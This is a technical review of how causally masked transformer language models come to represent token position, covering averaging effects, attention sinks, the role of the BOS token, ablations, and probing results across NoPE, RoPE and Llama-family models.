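If all $m$ tokens differ and attention is even, then $R = 1/m$, as before. In "a a a a", one token gets all the attention, so $R$ stays at 1 as the sequence grows. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to illustrate why NoPE models are hard to train. Ordinary prose lies between these extremes. If one word makes up 5% of a text, then under even attention $R$ can't settle below $0.05^2 = 0.0025$, its value for 400 different tokens. Chi and colleagues list repetition among the limits of their analysis and propose using word-frequency statistics to estimate its effect.

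Selective heads lose the signal faster. A head that gives 90% of its attention to the previous token has an $R$ of at least 0.81 at any index. Mildly uneven weights change only the constant. In *LEDiT*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025) analyse heads with random, moderately uneven weights and derive a variance of about $(2\sigma_V^2 + \mu_V^2)/(i+1)$ at index $i$, where $\mu_V$ and $\sigma_V^2$ are the mean and variance of the values. The $\mu_V^2$ term should not be there. The weights sum to one, so if every value equals $\mu_V$, the output is exactly $\mu_V$, with no variance. Their proof treats the weights as independent, which they can't be if their sum is fixed. Without that term, the variance is $2\sigma_V^2/(i+1)$, which is twice the value for even attention but depends on position in the same way.

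If the values instead have a nonzero mean, their average approaches that mean as the prefix grows, so the average's length levels off while the scatter around the mean continues to shrink. Position can then also affect how much of the output lies along the direction of the mean, which is the starting point of another account.

To test their prediction on images, Zhang and colleagues trained a diffusion transformer, which turns noise into a picture over many steps, with causal attention throughout. In the early denoising steps, the variance of the attention outputs fell with position roughly as $1/i$. Later it became irregular, which they attribute to growing correlations between parts of the emerging picture. Correlations between tokens should weaken the effect in language as well, though the measurements on Llama suggest that they don't remove it from the first layer.

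Gelberg and colleagues prove that if the token embeddings start close together, an untrained NoPE model attends almost evenly in every layer. They also bound the gradients that could make attention favour particular positions. Measured at initialisation, these gradients were far smaller in NoPE models than in RoPE models, and the gap widened with depth. Attention in a NoPE model therefore starts out nearly even and changes slowly during training. In some heads it may stay nearly even. The lowest layer of the model that Chi and colleagues trained was still close to uniform, and in 2019 Irie and colleagues had seen broad attention in the second and third layers of their decoders.

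### Why neighbours resemble each other

Position also affects the direction of an average. The output at index 100 includes everything that went into the output at index 99 plus one more token, so the two are nearly parallel. Take independent value vectors $v_1, v_2, \dots$ with mean zero and expected squared length $s^2$, and let $\bar v_m$ be the average of the first $m$. For $m < n$, the two averages share exactly $m$ vectors, and all products of different vectors are zero in expectation. This leaves

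$$\mathbb{E}[\bar v_m \cdot \bar v_n] = \frac{1}{mn}\, m s^2 = \frac{s^2}{n}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,|\bar v_m|^2 = \frac{s^2}{m}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,|\bar v_n|^2 = \frac{s^2}{n} .$$

In high dimensions the cosine of the angle between the two averages is therefore close to

$$\frac{s^2/n}{\sqrt{s^2/m}\,\sqrt{s^2/n}} = \sqrt{\frac{m}{n}} .$$

The average at index 100 has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the average at index 99, 0.71 with that at index 50 and 0.1 with that at index 1. The similarity depends on the ratio of the indices, not their distance, so the averages at indices 5 and 10 are as similar as those at 500 and 1,000. A single comparison can't determine one index unless the other is already available to the model.

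In this simple case the cosine is also the ratio of the two lengths, $|\bar v_n|/|\bar v_m|$. At this stage, similarity between a pair of vectors therefore carries the same information as the variance signal in a single vector, although Zuo and colleagues present it as an alternative. The two signals differ after normalisation, which removes the vectors' lengths but largely preserves their angles. Before normalisation, $\bar v_n$ has the same expected dot product with every earlier average, $s^2/n$, because the more distant averages are longer, which offsets their lower cosine. After normalisation, its dot product with nearby averages is larger. A later attention head whose queries and keys preserve similarity would then favour recent tokens even without positional encoding. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Behind RoPE* that the causal mask can produce such a preference for nearby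 pairs with no parameters.

Further layers raise all the cosines. *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts* (He et al., 2023) gives a formula for untrained attention-only models without residual connections. If $\Sigma_0$ contains the dot products between the input vectors and $\Pi$ is the product of the attention matrices, the dot products after those layers are $\Pi \Sigma_0 \Pi^\top$. With one evenly attending layer and no repeated tokens, the cosine between indices $m$ and $n$ is again $\sqrt{m/n}$. With two such layers and long prefixes, it is $\sqrt{m/n}\,\big(1 + \tfrac12 \ln(n/m)\big)$, which raises the cosine between indices 25 and 100 from 0.5 to 0.85. He et al. found that all the cosines in such models approach 1 at great depth.

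Residual connections counteract this by adding each token's own embedding, which is unrelated to the others. In the model that Chi and colleagues analysed, the cosine between the residual streams after the first attention layer is about 0.32 for indices 511 and 512, and 0.28 for indices 256 and 512. The closer pair is still more similar, but the difference is much smaller than it would be for the averages alone.

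### Similarity in trained models

Zuo and colleagues use an adjacency score to measure how well similarity tracks position. For each token $k$, they take all pairs of positions $i < j$ up to $k$ and compute the fraction in which the vector at $k$ is more similar to the one at $j$, the nearer position, than to the one at $i$. The score is the average of these fractions over all tokens. It is 1 if similarity always increases as positions get closer to $k$, and about 0.5 if similarities are random.

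The experiments used six-layer NoPE decoders with 10.6 million parameters, trained on four tasks with 20,000 examples and five random seeds for each. The tasks were adding numbers of up to three digits, reversing a string of up to 16 digits, finding where a digit first occurs in a string, and working out how a string had been reordered. Before training, the score was between 0.47 and 0.49 for the embeddings, between 0.97 and 0.99 after the first layer, and near 1 in all later layers. Similar models with unmasked attention did not show this pattern.

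In the trained models, the score rose to between 0.96 and 0.99 in the second and third layers and then declined. The researchers also used the score to measure how consistently the variance of each vector's components was ordered by position.

| Task (trained models) | Similarity, layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Variance, layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
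| Reversal | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Indexing | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Ordering | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.43 |

Zuo and colleagues conclude that variance alone is not enough. Results from the last layer support this on three of the four tasks, but in the first layer variance was the better ordered of the two measures on every task except addition. Chi and colleagues had likewise found that their theory fits the lowest layer best.

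The similarity pattern appeared in models with 6, 12 and 24 layers and at three widths. As the averaging account predicts, it disappeared when the researchers initialised the weights with a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 0.02, with pattern scores between 0.55 and 0.73. In their 384-dimensional model, the estimated variance of the scaled attention scores, $d^2\sigma^4$, is about 236 at the larger standard deviation, so a head gives nearly all its attention to one or two tokens, and overlapping prefixes no longer produce similar outputs.

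Zuo and colleagues trained four-layer nonlinear probes to predict a token's index from one of three inputs: its whole vector, the variance of that vector, or its cosine similarity with the vector at the last position. Cosine similarity gave the best predictions in almost every layer, before and after training. But the comparison favours cosine similarity because all the inputs had 32 tokens, so a cosine of $\sqrt{m/32}$ with the last vector determines $m$. The mask prevents the token at index $m$ from attending to the last token, so it can't compute this similarity. The last token could use similarity to locate earlier ones, but this doesn't show that each token holds its own index.

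In the untrained models, the whole vector gave the worst predictions, and Zuo and colleagues infer that these models contain no absolute position information. Chi and colleagues had recovered position from untrained activations, but under easier conditions. Zuo and colleagues trained their probes on strings of the digits 5 to 9 and tested them on the digits 0 to 4, so the test embeddings were absent from the probes' training data. With only five different digits, the relative variance $R$ also levels off quickly. Under even attention, its expected value is 0.25 at index 16 and 0.225 at index 32, whereas without repetition it would halve from 0.063 to 0.031. The two results are compatible if the variance signal exists but is easily obscured by variation in which tokens the text contains.

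These results do not establish which information the trained models use to infer position. Every reversal prompt begins with the same characters, "rev(", so a model could count from them, and averaging would still produce the similarity pattern. Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that neither signal is likely to explain the perfect accuracy models can reach on such tasks, since probes recover position from both only imperfectly. Gurnee and colleagues changed the character count inside a trained model to see whether its answers changed, but neither Zuo and colleagues nor Chi and colleagues did the same with the variance or the similarities.

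## The first tokens as the source of position for later ones

In principle, one attention layer can give every token a signal of its index, either through the share of attention that a marker receives or through an average that shrinks as the index grows. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a slower process, in which the first few tokens become distinct after one layer and later tokens take their positions from them over the following layers.

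They made six versions of TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters and RoPE, by continuing its training with different forms of attention. Each version was trained on 50 billion more tokens, with inputs of 2,048 tokens. Three versions had full attention, with RoPE, ALiBi or no encoding. The other three had windowed attention, where a token attends only to the most recent tokens. One of these used RoPE with a window of 512 tokens, and the other two used no encoding, with windows of 512 and 80 tokens. They computed positional vectors for each version from 32,000 texts.

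### Why only a few tokens stand out at first

After the first layer, the positional vectors of roughly the first four tokens were far apart, while those of all later tokens were close together. Dong and colleagues infer that only the first tokens carry positional information at that stage. By the seventh layer, the vectors were evenly spread across the whole context. A NoPE model they trained from scratch had the same first-layer pattern, as did the larger RoPE models Llama-3-8B, Yi-9B and Qwen1.5-7B.

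Averages can't support so strong a conclusion, since they miss the fall in variance that Chi and colleagues describe. As Dong and colleagues show, if a head attends evenly to values with the same mean $\bar v$ at every index, its mean output is always $\bar v$. A BOS token does leave a trace in the average, because its value is the same in every text. With BOS at the start, the mean output at index $n$ is

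$$\bar v + \frac{1}{n}\,(v_{\mathrm{BOS}} - \bar v) .$$

A plot of these points would show a few early tokens apart from a clump of later ones near $\bar v$. The points carry the same $1/n$ signal from which Kazemnejad and colleagues' feed-forward layer recovers every index. A layer that turned $1/n$ into $n$ would also turn the clump into evenly spaced points, so the change between the first and seventh layers is as consistent with counting as with gradual spreading.

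Dong and colleagues' own explanation doesn't need a BOS token. It relies on heads preferring some tokens to others. In their example, each token has a random number $e$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, which serves as both its score and its value. Tokens with a large $e$ get more weight, and a longer prefix offers more of them. The mean output is therefore 0 at the first token, about 0.37 at the second, and approaches

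$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[e\,\exp(e)]}{\mathbb{E}[\exp(e)]} = 1$$

as the prefix grows. By the hundredth token it is within a few percent of this limit. Dong and colleagues simulated 10,000 random sequences and found a steep early rise followed by a plateau, both with RoPE and without it. A simple preference among tokens is thus enough to make the opening of a text differ, on average, from the rest.

### Passing position from window to window

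Windowed attention is a better test of the spreading account because most tokens cannot attend directly to the start of the text. With a window of 512, every token after the 512th averages over exactly 512 tokens in the first layer, so neither a marker's share nor the size of the average can distinguish these tokens. In the second layer, a token can attend to others up to one window back, some of which had the start in their own window. Information from the start can therefore travel one window further with each layer, and all tokens beyond its reach have the same positional vector.

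Dong and colleagues counted a positional vector as distinct if its cosine similarity with one from beyond this distance was below 0.99. After the first layer, only the first few tokens had distinct vectors. That number grew by about 512 with each layer, so all 2,048 tokens in the context would have them after about five layers. With an 80-token window, TinyLlama's 22 layers can carry information about 1,760 tokens from the start, which is less than the full context.

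The architecture sets the upper limit here, but a trained model won't necessarily come so close to it. The experiment therefore shows that position can spread from token to token, but not how precise the result is, since a similarity below 0.99 only means that two vectors differ. A model with full attention doesn't need to pass position along this way, because every token can attend to the first one in every layer.

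### Deleting the first tokens' values

To test whether later tokens depend on the first ones under full attention, Dong and colleagues removed parts of the value vectors. They split each vector into the mean over all texts and indices, a positional basis (the average at that index minus this mean), and a content part that varies between texts. They compared the positional vectors of tokens after the 256th with the originals, using cosine similarity averaged over layers.

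| Part removed | From tokens | NoPE: similarity | NoPE: perplexity | RoPE: similarity | RoPE: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 1 | 7.56 | 1 | 6.06 |
| Whole value | 1–4 | −0.16 | >1,000 | 0.84 | 11.98 |
| Whole value | 4–256 | 0.98 | 8.97 | 0.99 | 6.44 |
| Positional basis | 1–4 | −0.18 | >1,000 | 0.17 | >1,000 |
| Positional basis | 4–256 | 0.90 | 10.23 | 0.99 | 6.11 |
| Content part | 1–4 | 1.00 | 8.20 | 1.00 | 6.63 |
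| Content part | 4–256 | 0.95 | 10.55 | 0.96 | 6.85 |

Removing the values of the first four tokens did far more harm than removing those of about 250 tokens after them. Deleting the content of the first four changed almost nothing, so their effect came from the part that is the same in every text. Dong and colleagues conclude that the first tokens act as anchors for the positions of later ones.

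The effect was much weaker in the RoPE model, except when only the positional basis was removed. The attention sink probably explains why removing part of the vector did more damage than removing all of it. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's values are much smaller than those of other tokens, so setting them to zero changes little. Removing only the basis replaces them with an average-sized value. Heads that attend mostly to the first token then add this larger vector, instead of one near zero, to every token's residual stream.

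If so, the collapse is weak evidence about where position comes from. A model with a perplexity above 1,000 has stopped predicting text, and its positional vectors may have changed for many reasons. The similarity score is also weak evidence because the vectors it compares include the mean shared by all indices. If the part that varies with the index were perpendicular to this mean and a tenth as long, erasing that part completely would still leave a cosine of 0.995. A score of 0.84 or even 0.98 therefore does not prove that positional information survived.

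Results from other models vary widely. In these tests, Dong and colleagues removed values only after the first layer, and their second group was tokens 32 to 256.

| Model | Similarity without the first tokens' values | Perplexity before and after | Similarity without their positional basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.75 | 6.74 → 16.27 | 0.21 |
| Yi-9B | 0.98 | 7.08 → 8.03 | 0.54 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 0.98 | 7.97 → 9.51 | 0.74 |
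| NoPE model trained from scratch | 0.70 | 11.03 → 224.74 | 0.41 |

The NoPE model trained from scratch kept a similarity of 0.70, so the other model's value of −0.16 may be partly due to how Dong and colleagues made it, by removing RoPE from a finished model. Later tokens also mattered more in the model trained from scratch, since removing the values of tokens 32 to 256 doubled its perplexity to 22.36. A gentler intervention supports the anchoring account better. Dong and colleagues doubled the NoPE model's context length by multiplying attention scores by 1.2. Scaling only the scores involving the first tokens stretched the positional vectors by 2.38, almost as much as the 2.56 from scaling all the scores.

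### How the first token becomes recognisable

If later tokens take their position from the first one, the model must be able to recognise it. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, traced how Llama models do this when there is no BOS token. Like Kiya and colleagues, they start from the fact that only the first token's attention output is not mixed with other tokens' values. The feed-forward layers amplify this difference, and within two layers the first token has a very large vector that points in nearly the same direction whatever the token is.

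To estimate the difference, Peng and colleagues assume that every value vector has length 1 and leans towards a shared direction $u$:

$$v_j = \alpha\, u + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\; s_j ,$$

where $\alpha$ is the cosine of the angle between $v_j$ and $u$, and each $s_j$ is an independent random unit vector at right angles to $u$. A head with weights $a_1, \dots, a_n$ outputs

$$c = \sum_j a_j v_j = \alpha\, u + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\, \sum_j a_j s_j ,$$

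because the weights sum to one. The two parts are at right angles, so their squared lengths add. The products of different $s_j$ vanish on average, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\,|c|^2 = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_j a_j^2 .$$

With $\alpha = 0$, this is the relative variance $R$ of a text without repeated words. A shared direction sets a lower limit on the length, which falls from 1 at the first token towards $\alpha$.

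Peng and colleagues measured the length of the first layer's attention output in Llama-3.1-8B without BOS, numbering tokens from 0. The last column below gives the formula's prediction for even attention. The prediction is scaled to match the first measurement, and $\alpha = 0.67$ is chosen to match the last.

| Index (from 0) | Visible tokens | Measured length | Formula, even attention |
|---|---|---|---|
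| 0 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 9 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 17 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| 32 | 33 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 64 | 65 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The measured length falls more slowly at first, as it would if early tokens attended unevenly. Half of the total drop comes within the first five tokens, and the last 48 account for only 0.04. Length therefore helps distinguish the first token from the rest but is a poor guide to a late token's index.

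However, the feed-forward layers don't seem to detect length alone. In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) multiplied the attention output $o$ of the eleventh token in Llama-2-7B by a constant $\lambda$, and no sink formed there. When they amplified only the output's deviation from the average value $\mu$, replacing $o$ with $\mu + \lambda(o - \mu)$, the token became a strong sink. In Peng and colleagues' formula, the second change enlarges the part of the output specific to the token but not the shared part. If the eleventh token attended evenly, a $\lambda$ of about 3.3 (the square root of 11) would make its individual part as large as that of a single unmixed value. Preventing the token from attending to all earlier ones also made it a sink, consistent with Kiya and colleagues' similar test on the sixteenth token.

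Peng and colleagues also argue that an unmixed output varies less in direction across texts, but their formula implies the opposite. With $\alpha = 0.67$, the outputs of two different first tokens would have an average cosine similarity of about 0.45. Averaging 65 tokens evenly cancels most of their individual parts, so outputs from two different texts would have a cosine similarity of about 0.98. The first token's nearly fixed direction must therefore come mostly from the feed-forward layers.

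Li, Jiang and colleagues found that unit 7890 in the second feed-forward layer of Llama-2-7B appears to be largely responsible for the first token's extreme activations. Llama's feed-forward layers multiply two linear projections of the input, after passing one of them through a gating function, so an input that aligns with a unit's weights in both projections produces a very large response. Unit 7890 has unusually large weights in both. The first token activates it strongly, and later tokens barely do. Its output weights are near zero for most components of the residual stream and large for the few where the first token's extreme activations appear. The attention sink begins in the next layer.

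In Llama-3.2-3B with BOS, Ruscio and colleagues found that the length of the first token's vector grew from 1.13 at the embedding to 19.9 after the first layer and 594 by the sixth. They point out that this vector depends at every layer only on the same token's vector at the layer before. With BOS in first place, it was identical in all eight prompts they compared. Later tokens therefore have a fixed reference vector, which a head needs in order to count from a marker.

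RoPE contributes little to how models recognize the first token. When Kiya and colleagues rotated the first token's key as if it were at a randomly chosen later index, the share of heads with an attention sink at the first token barely changed in four of five models without BOS (from 92% to 91% in Llama-3.2-3B, for example). In Mistral-7B, it rose from 3% to 15%.

Not every model follows the same two-layer route. Qwen3-4B forms a prominent sink only after layer 7, according to Peng and colleagues. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traced the sink in GPT-2-style models to a learned bias in the queries, the first feed-forward layer's processing of the position vectors, and the structure of the key matrix. Models that lack any one of these still develop sinks.

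A model can have a marker that isn't a token. OpenAI's gpt-oss adds a learned constant to the denominator of each head's softmax. Fu, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Attention Needs to Focus* that gpt-oss keeps its sink pattern on an input of one repeated word, while Llama 2 loses its own. The constant works like a BOS token whose value vector is zero. With $n$ identical tokens, their combined attention weight is $n/(n+k)$, where $k$ depends on the constant and on the tokens' score. Because the weights don't sum to one, the head's output can vary with $n$ even though all the value vectors are the same.

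### Removing BOS and moving it

Researchers disagree about whether a model trained with BOS recognises its first token by position or by identity. If the model relies on identity and infers later positions by counting from BOS, removing BOS would make it lose the count, and moving BOS would make the count start from the wrong place.

Peng and colleagues removed BOS from 1,024 web texts of up to 64 tokens and measured the share of heads that gave the first position more than 0.3 of the attention. They published averages over all layers, over all but the first, and over all but the first two. Subtracting these averages gives approximate values for each of the first two layers.

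| Model | Layer 1, with BOS | Layer 2, with BOS | Layers 1–2, without BOS | Later layers, with BOS | Later layers, without BOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 99% | 0% | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 64% | 100% | 0% | 91.5% | 90.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78% | 100% | 0% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 62% | 99% | about 1% | 87.9% | 1.9% |

The Llama models can evidently detect the first token in two ways. When the first token is BOS, they identify it immediately by its embedding. Without BOS, no head has a sink in the first two layers, but from the third layer on the sink is almost as common as it is with BOS. We would expect this delay if the second feed-forward layer does the amplifying. Mistral has only the first method, and its sink nearly disappears without BOS.

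Ruscio and colleagues conclude instead that the sink belongs to a particular token in Llama too. They used 64 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens each and, for each position, took the head that gave it the most attention on average.

| Model | Input | Attention to first position | Attention to ninth position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | BOS moved to ninth position | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Uncommon random token in place of BOS | below 0.05 | – |
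| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Unchanged | 0.27 | – |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | BOS moved to ninth position | – | 0.94 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Uncommon random token in place of BOS | below 0.40 | – |

When BOS is moved, a sink clearly forms at its new position. But in Llama the first position still has a maximum of 0.59 when it holds an ordinary word, which is hard to explain if the sink depends only on the token. The Mistral figures don't show that replacing BOS suppresses the sink, because "below 0.40" could mean no change from 0.27.

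The results conflict most sharply for Llama-3.2-1B with BOS replaced. Ruscio and colleagues found that no head gave the first position as much as 0.05 of its attention, whereas Peng and colleagues found that about nine in ten heads from the third layer on gave it more than 0.3. Ruscio and colleagues' longer inputs can't account for the difference, because a head that averages 0.3 over the first 64 tokens would still average 0.075 over 256 even if it gave the first token no attention after the 64th token.

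A difference in layers might explain this, since Peng and colleagues' averages also imply no sinks in the first two layers without BOS. Ruscio and colleagues don't give the layer for these measurements, but if they measured one of the first two, the 0.59 for an ordinary word is hard to explain. The uncommon tokens they used as replacements may be worse markers than ordinary words, although Gu and colleagues found that Llama models keep their sinks on random tokens. Repeating the replacement with both common and uncommon tokens, and reporting every layer, should settle the question.

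Kiya and colleagues' results fall between the two views. They swapped BOS with the sixteenth token in 100 passages of 64 tokens, used the same threshold of 0.3, and averaged over all layers.

| Model | First position, before | First position, after | BOS in sixteenth position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93% | 92% | 76% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 99% | 89% | 43% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 98% | 17% | 64% |

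In the Llama models, the first position keeps its sink and BOS creates another. The two percentages for Llama-3.2-3B add up to more than 100, so at least 32% of its heads must have both sinks. In Mistral, most of the sink moves with BOS. So both explanations are partly right, and how much each one matters depends on the model. Ruscio and colleagues' figure of 0.59 for the first position in Llama fits this reading, but their figure of less than 0.05 doesn't.

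### Why Mistral depends on BOS

Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to sliding-window attention. In long training texts, the first token falls outside the window of later tokens, so Mistral would have been less likely to learn to recognise it by its position. They didn't test this explanation, and it is doubtful for the version they used, 0.3, because Mistral's release notes list the sliding window as removed in version 0.2.

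Training influences which token becomes the marker. Fu and colleagues inserted a fixed token at a chosen position in every text during pretraining. When that position was close to the start, the sink formed on the inserted token instead of the first one, but from about the sixteenth position on, the sink stayed on the first token. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks form whether or not pretraining includes BOS, although always putting BOS first changes how the model builds them. In Gemma 7B, removing BOS made the attention patterns much smoother.

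Peng and colleagues trained models of about 1.4 billion parameters with and without a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. After 20 billion training tokens, 36% of heads had an attention sink with BOS and 10% without. After 100 billion, 77% had one with BOS and 80% without. A model can learn to recognise its first token without BOS, but it takes longer. Peng and colleagues suggest that learning is slower because the model must predict the second token from a different word each time, which keeps changing the first token's representation, while BOS always requires the same prediction.

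Another test opened the text with several copies of the same token, which should impair a model that infers position from the first one. In Llama-3.2-1B, going from one copy to eight raised the loss on the remaining text by 0.70 when the repeated token was BOS and by 0.34 when it was an ordinary word. In Mistral without BOS, which has hardly any attention sink, repeating an ordinary word raised the loss by only 0.05. These results are consistent with Llama inferring position from its first token and Mistral not doing so. But the extra copies also split the sink's attention, which could impair predictions even in a model that never uses the first token to infer position.

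## What probes recover from models without positional encoding and from Llama-style models

Counting from a marker, averaging over a growing prefix, and passing position along from the first tokens could each leave a trace of a token's index in the residual stream. Haviv and colleagues gave the most direct evidence of such a trace in a language model trained without positional encoding. The evidence for RoPE models is more scattered, and little of it comes from probes of the index itself.

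### A probe on a model with no encoding

Haviv and colleagues trained models of 1.3 billion parameters and 24 layers on part of the Pile, changing only how the model received position. They made the same comparison with a model of 247 million parameters trained on Wikipedia articles. The perplexities were:

| Positional encoding | Wikipedia, 512 tokens | Pile, 256 tokens | Pile, 1,024 tokens | Pile, 2,048 tokens |
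|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.97 | 14.98 | 13.10 | 12.87 |
| Learned vectors | 20.42 | 14.94 | 13.05 | 12.72 |
| Sinusoidal vectors | 20.16 | 14.84 | 12.93 | 12.62 |
| ALiBi | 19.71 | 14.65 | 12.51 | 12.06 |

With inputs of 1,024 tokens, the NoPE model is only 0.05 worse than the model with learned vectors. The gap grows to 0.15 at 2,048 tokens, still small. The gap on Wikipedia is 0.55, but Haviv and colleagues point out that random seeds alone can produce differences of up to 0.9 on that dataset, at least with longer inputs. A model that predicts text this well must get information about word order from somewhere, though it need not hold an index of each token's position.

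They trained a separate probe on the output of each layer of the 1.3-billion-parameter models to look for position information. Each probe was a two-layer ReLU network that predicted one of the 1,024 possible position indices. Random guessing would give an average error of about 341 positions.

In the first layer of the NoPE model, the probe did no better than a random baseline. Within four layers it could recover approximate positions, and by the middle of the network it did about as well as the probe on the model with learned position vectors. In the last layers, the probes became much less accurate for all the models. The gradual rise suggests that the trained model needs more than one layer to complete the count, whereas Kazemnejad and colleagues' hand-set weights need only one. The probe could have missed a weak early signal, though, as Chi and colleagues suspected of the low layers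 in their own experiment.

The probe also recovered less about the index from the ALiBi model than from the NoPE model, although the ALiBi model predicted text best, with the lowest perplexity of the four. ALiBi may make the index harder to infer because its distance penalty reduces the influence of the first tokens on later ones.

### Why the type of probe matters

Haviv and colleagues probed for position with a two-layer ReLU network, which is not linear, although *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) cites them as having shown that a linear probe can recover position. The difference between linear and nonlinear probes is large for the signals that the theories predict.

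Suppose one component of the residual stream equals exactly $1/n$ at index $n$. A small ReLU network can convert this number into $n$, but a linear regression can't. Over indices 1 to 1,024, the best linear fit explains less than 6% of the variance in $n$, because nearly all the variation in $1/n$ occurs within the first few tokens.

A linear classifier is more powerful than a linear regression here. Let $x$ be the value of the component, and give each candidate index $k$ the score

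$$s_k(x) = \frac{2}{k}\,x - \frac{1}{k^2} = x^2 - \left(x - \frac1k\right)^2 .$$

The score is linear in $x$ and highest for the $k$ whose $1/k$ is closest to $x$, so the classifier would identify every index correctly. Training would be unlikely to find these weights for late tokens, since at index 1,000 the correct score exceeds its neighbour's by only about $10^{-12}$. Still, "a linear probe recovers position" can mean either that a linear classifier identifies the index or that a linear regression predicts it, and a failed regression does not show that the index is absent.

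### The missing probe for Llama-style models

Nobody seems to have published a comparable test for Llama, Pythia, Qwen, Gemma or Mistral that trains a linear probe for token index at each layer and reports its error at a stated context length. This is surprising, since the weights are public and the experiment takes little compute.

A few studies come close. T-Tech's linear probes recovered the number of characters since the last line break from several of these models, but that count restarts on every line. *How Much is Left?* (2026) fits linear probes to the number of tokens a model still has to write. At token $t$ of an answer of $T$ tokens, the target is $T - t$, which depends on the answer's total length as well as the token's position in it. Ruscio and colleagues did fit the linear direction that best predicts a token's index, as a step in an ablation. They removed that direction from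 the activations to see whether the traces of position in attention would disappear.

In one direct probe of token index in a RoPE text encoder without a causal mask, *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) reports an $R^2$ of at most 0.32 over 512 positions. This result is weak evidence about Llama, because a decoder can also get position information from its causal mask.

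### The shape of the averages

Most of the evidence on Llama-style models comes from positional vectors. Song and Zhong estimated that these vectors vary in about nine dimensions in Llama 2, about ten in BLOOM, and between eleven and twelve in GPT-2. In all three models, the vectors change smoothly from one index to the next and form a curve. The curve may collapse into fewer dimensions in the last few layers. Haviv and colleagues' probes also lost accuracy in the last layers.

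The low number of dimensions follows largely from the smoothness, as Song and Zhong prove. Let $G$ be the $T \times T$ matrix of cosines between the positional vectors, and let $G_k$ be an approximation of it that uses only the $k$ slowest cosine waves. Then some such approximation satisfies

$$\frac1T\,\|G - G_k\| \;\le\; \frac{6}{(8k)^m}\, D_m ,$$

where $D_m$ is the largest $m$-th-order difference between neighbouring entries of $G$, after a reflection that removes edge effects. With nine waves and $m = 2$, the factor in front of $D_m$ is about 0.001. Any signal that changes smoothly enough with the index will therefore produce a low-dimensional curve, whichever mechanism is behind it.

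The positional part also varies more across datasets in Llama 2 than in GPT-2. Its size relative to the full activations was 0.14 on web text, 0.07 on Wikipedia and 0.21 on GitHub code in Llama 2. In GPT-2 it was 0.84 on web text and 0.76 on Wikipedia. Code files often open in standard ways, so some of what looks like position in Llama 2 could be content that typically appears there. The directions that encode position also overlap more with those that encode topic in Llama 2. On web text, the average cosine similarity between positional and topic averages was 0.05 in GPT-2 and 0.19 in Llama 2. On Wikipedia, it was 0.32 in Llama 2.

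*Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) plotted such averages for the original LLaMA-7B. The study used 64 passages of 2,048 tokens from a collection of books, each with BOS in front, and rescaled every activation to length 1. It averaged over the passages and over 22 of the 32 layers, then reduced the result to six dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. In the first few dimensions, the early positions form a long tail that leads into a dense cloud of later ones. In the remaining dimensions, the cloud has no visible order. The study does not establish whether RoPE produces this pattern or whether it arises because attention outputs converge as the number of previous tokens grows.

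The second possibility is consistent with the BOS token's $1/n$ contribution to the averages. Under uniform attention, the average output has covered 95% of the distance to its limit by index 20, and the last 5% is spread over the other 2,000 or so positions.

But the unordered cloud in the LLaMA-7B plots may also be partly noise, which makes it poor evidence that late tokens lack positional information. Averaging over 64 passages reduces the variation due to content by a factor of only eight, and averaging over layers removes little more, because a passage's content persists from layer to layer. The remaining variation, about an eighth, is roughly the size of the whole positional part that Song and Zhong measured in Llama 2. Dong and colleagues averaged over 32,000 texts, which reduces the noise by a factor of about 180, and found that the positional vectors of their TinyLlama models were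 evenly spread by the seventh layer.

### Components that drift with position

Yu and colleagues looked for position information in individual components of the residual stream. They averaged activations over 2,000 randomly generated strings of length 1,000, discarded the first 30 tokens (where some values are enormous), and smoothed the rest with a moving average over 100 positions. They then fitted a cubic curve to each component in each layer and kept the components whose curve rose or fell throughout the input in more than a quarter of the layers.

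Every decoder that Yu and colleagues examined had such components, usually dozens or hundreds. Clear examples are component 213 in Mistral-7B, component 2,393 in Llama-2-7B and component 1,156 in a version of TinyLlama with no positional encoding. Some of these components may be accidental, because a cubic fitted to noise can also rise throughout by chance and neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream. The researchers therefore also ranked the components by smoothness. The top-ranked ones follow a visible trend across most layers.

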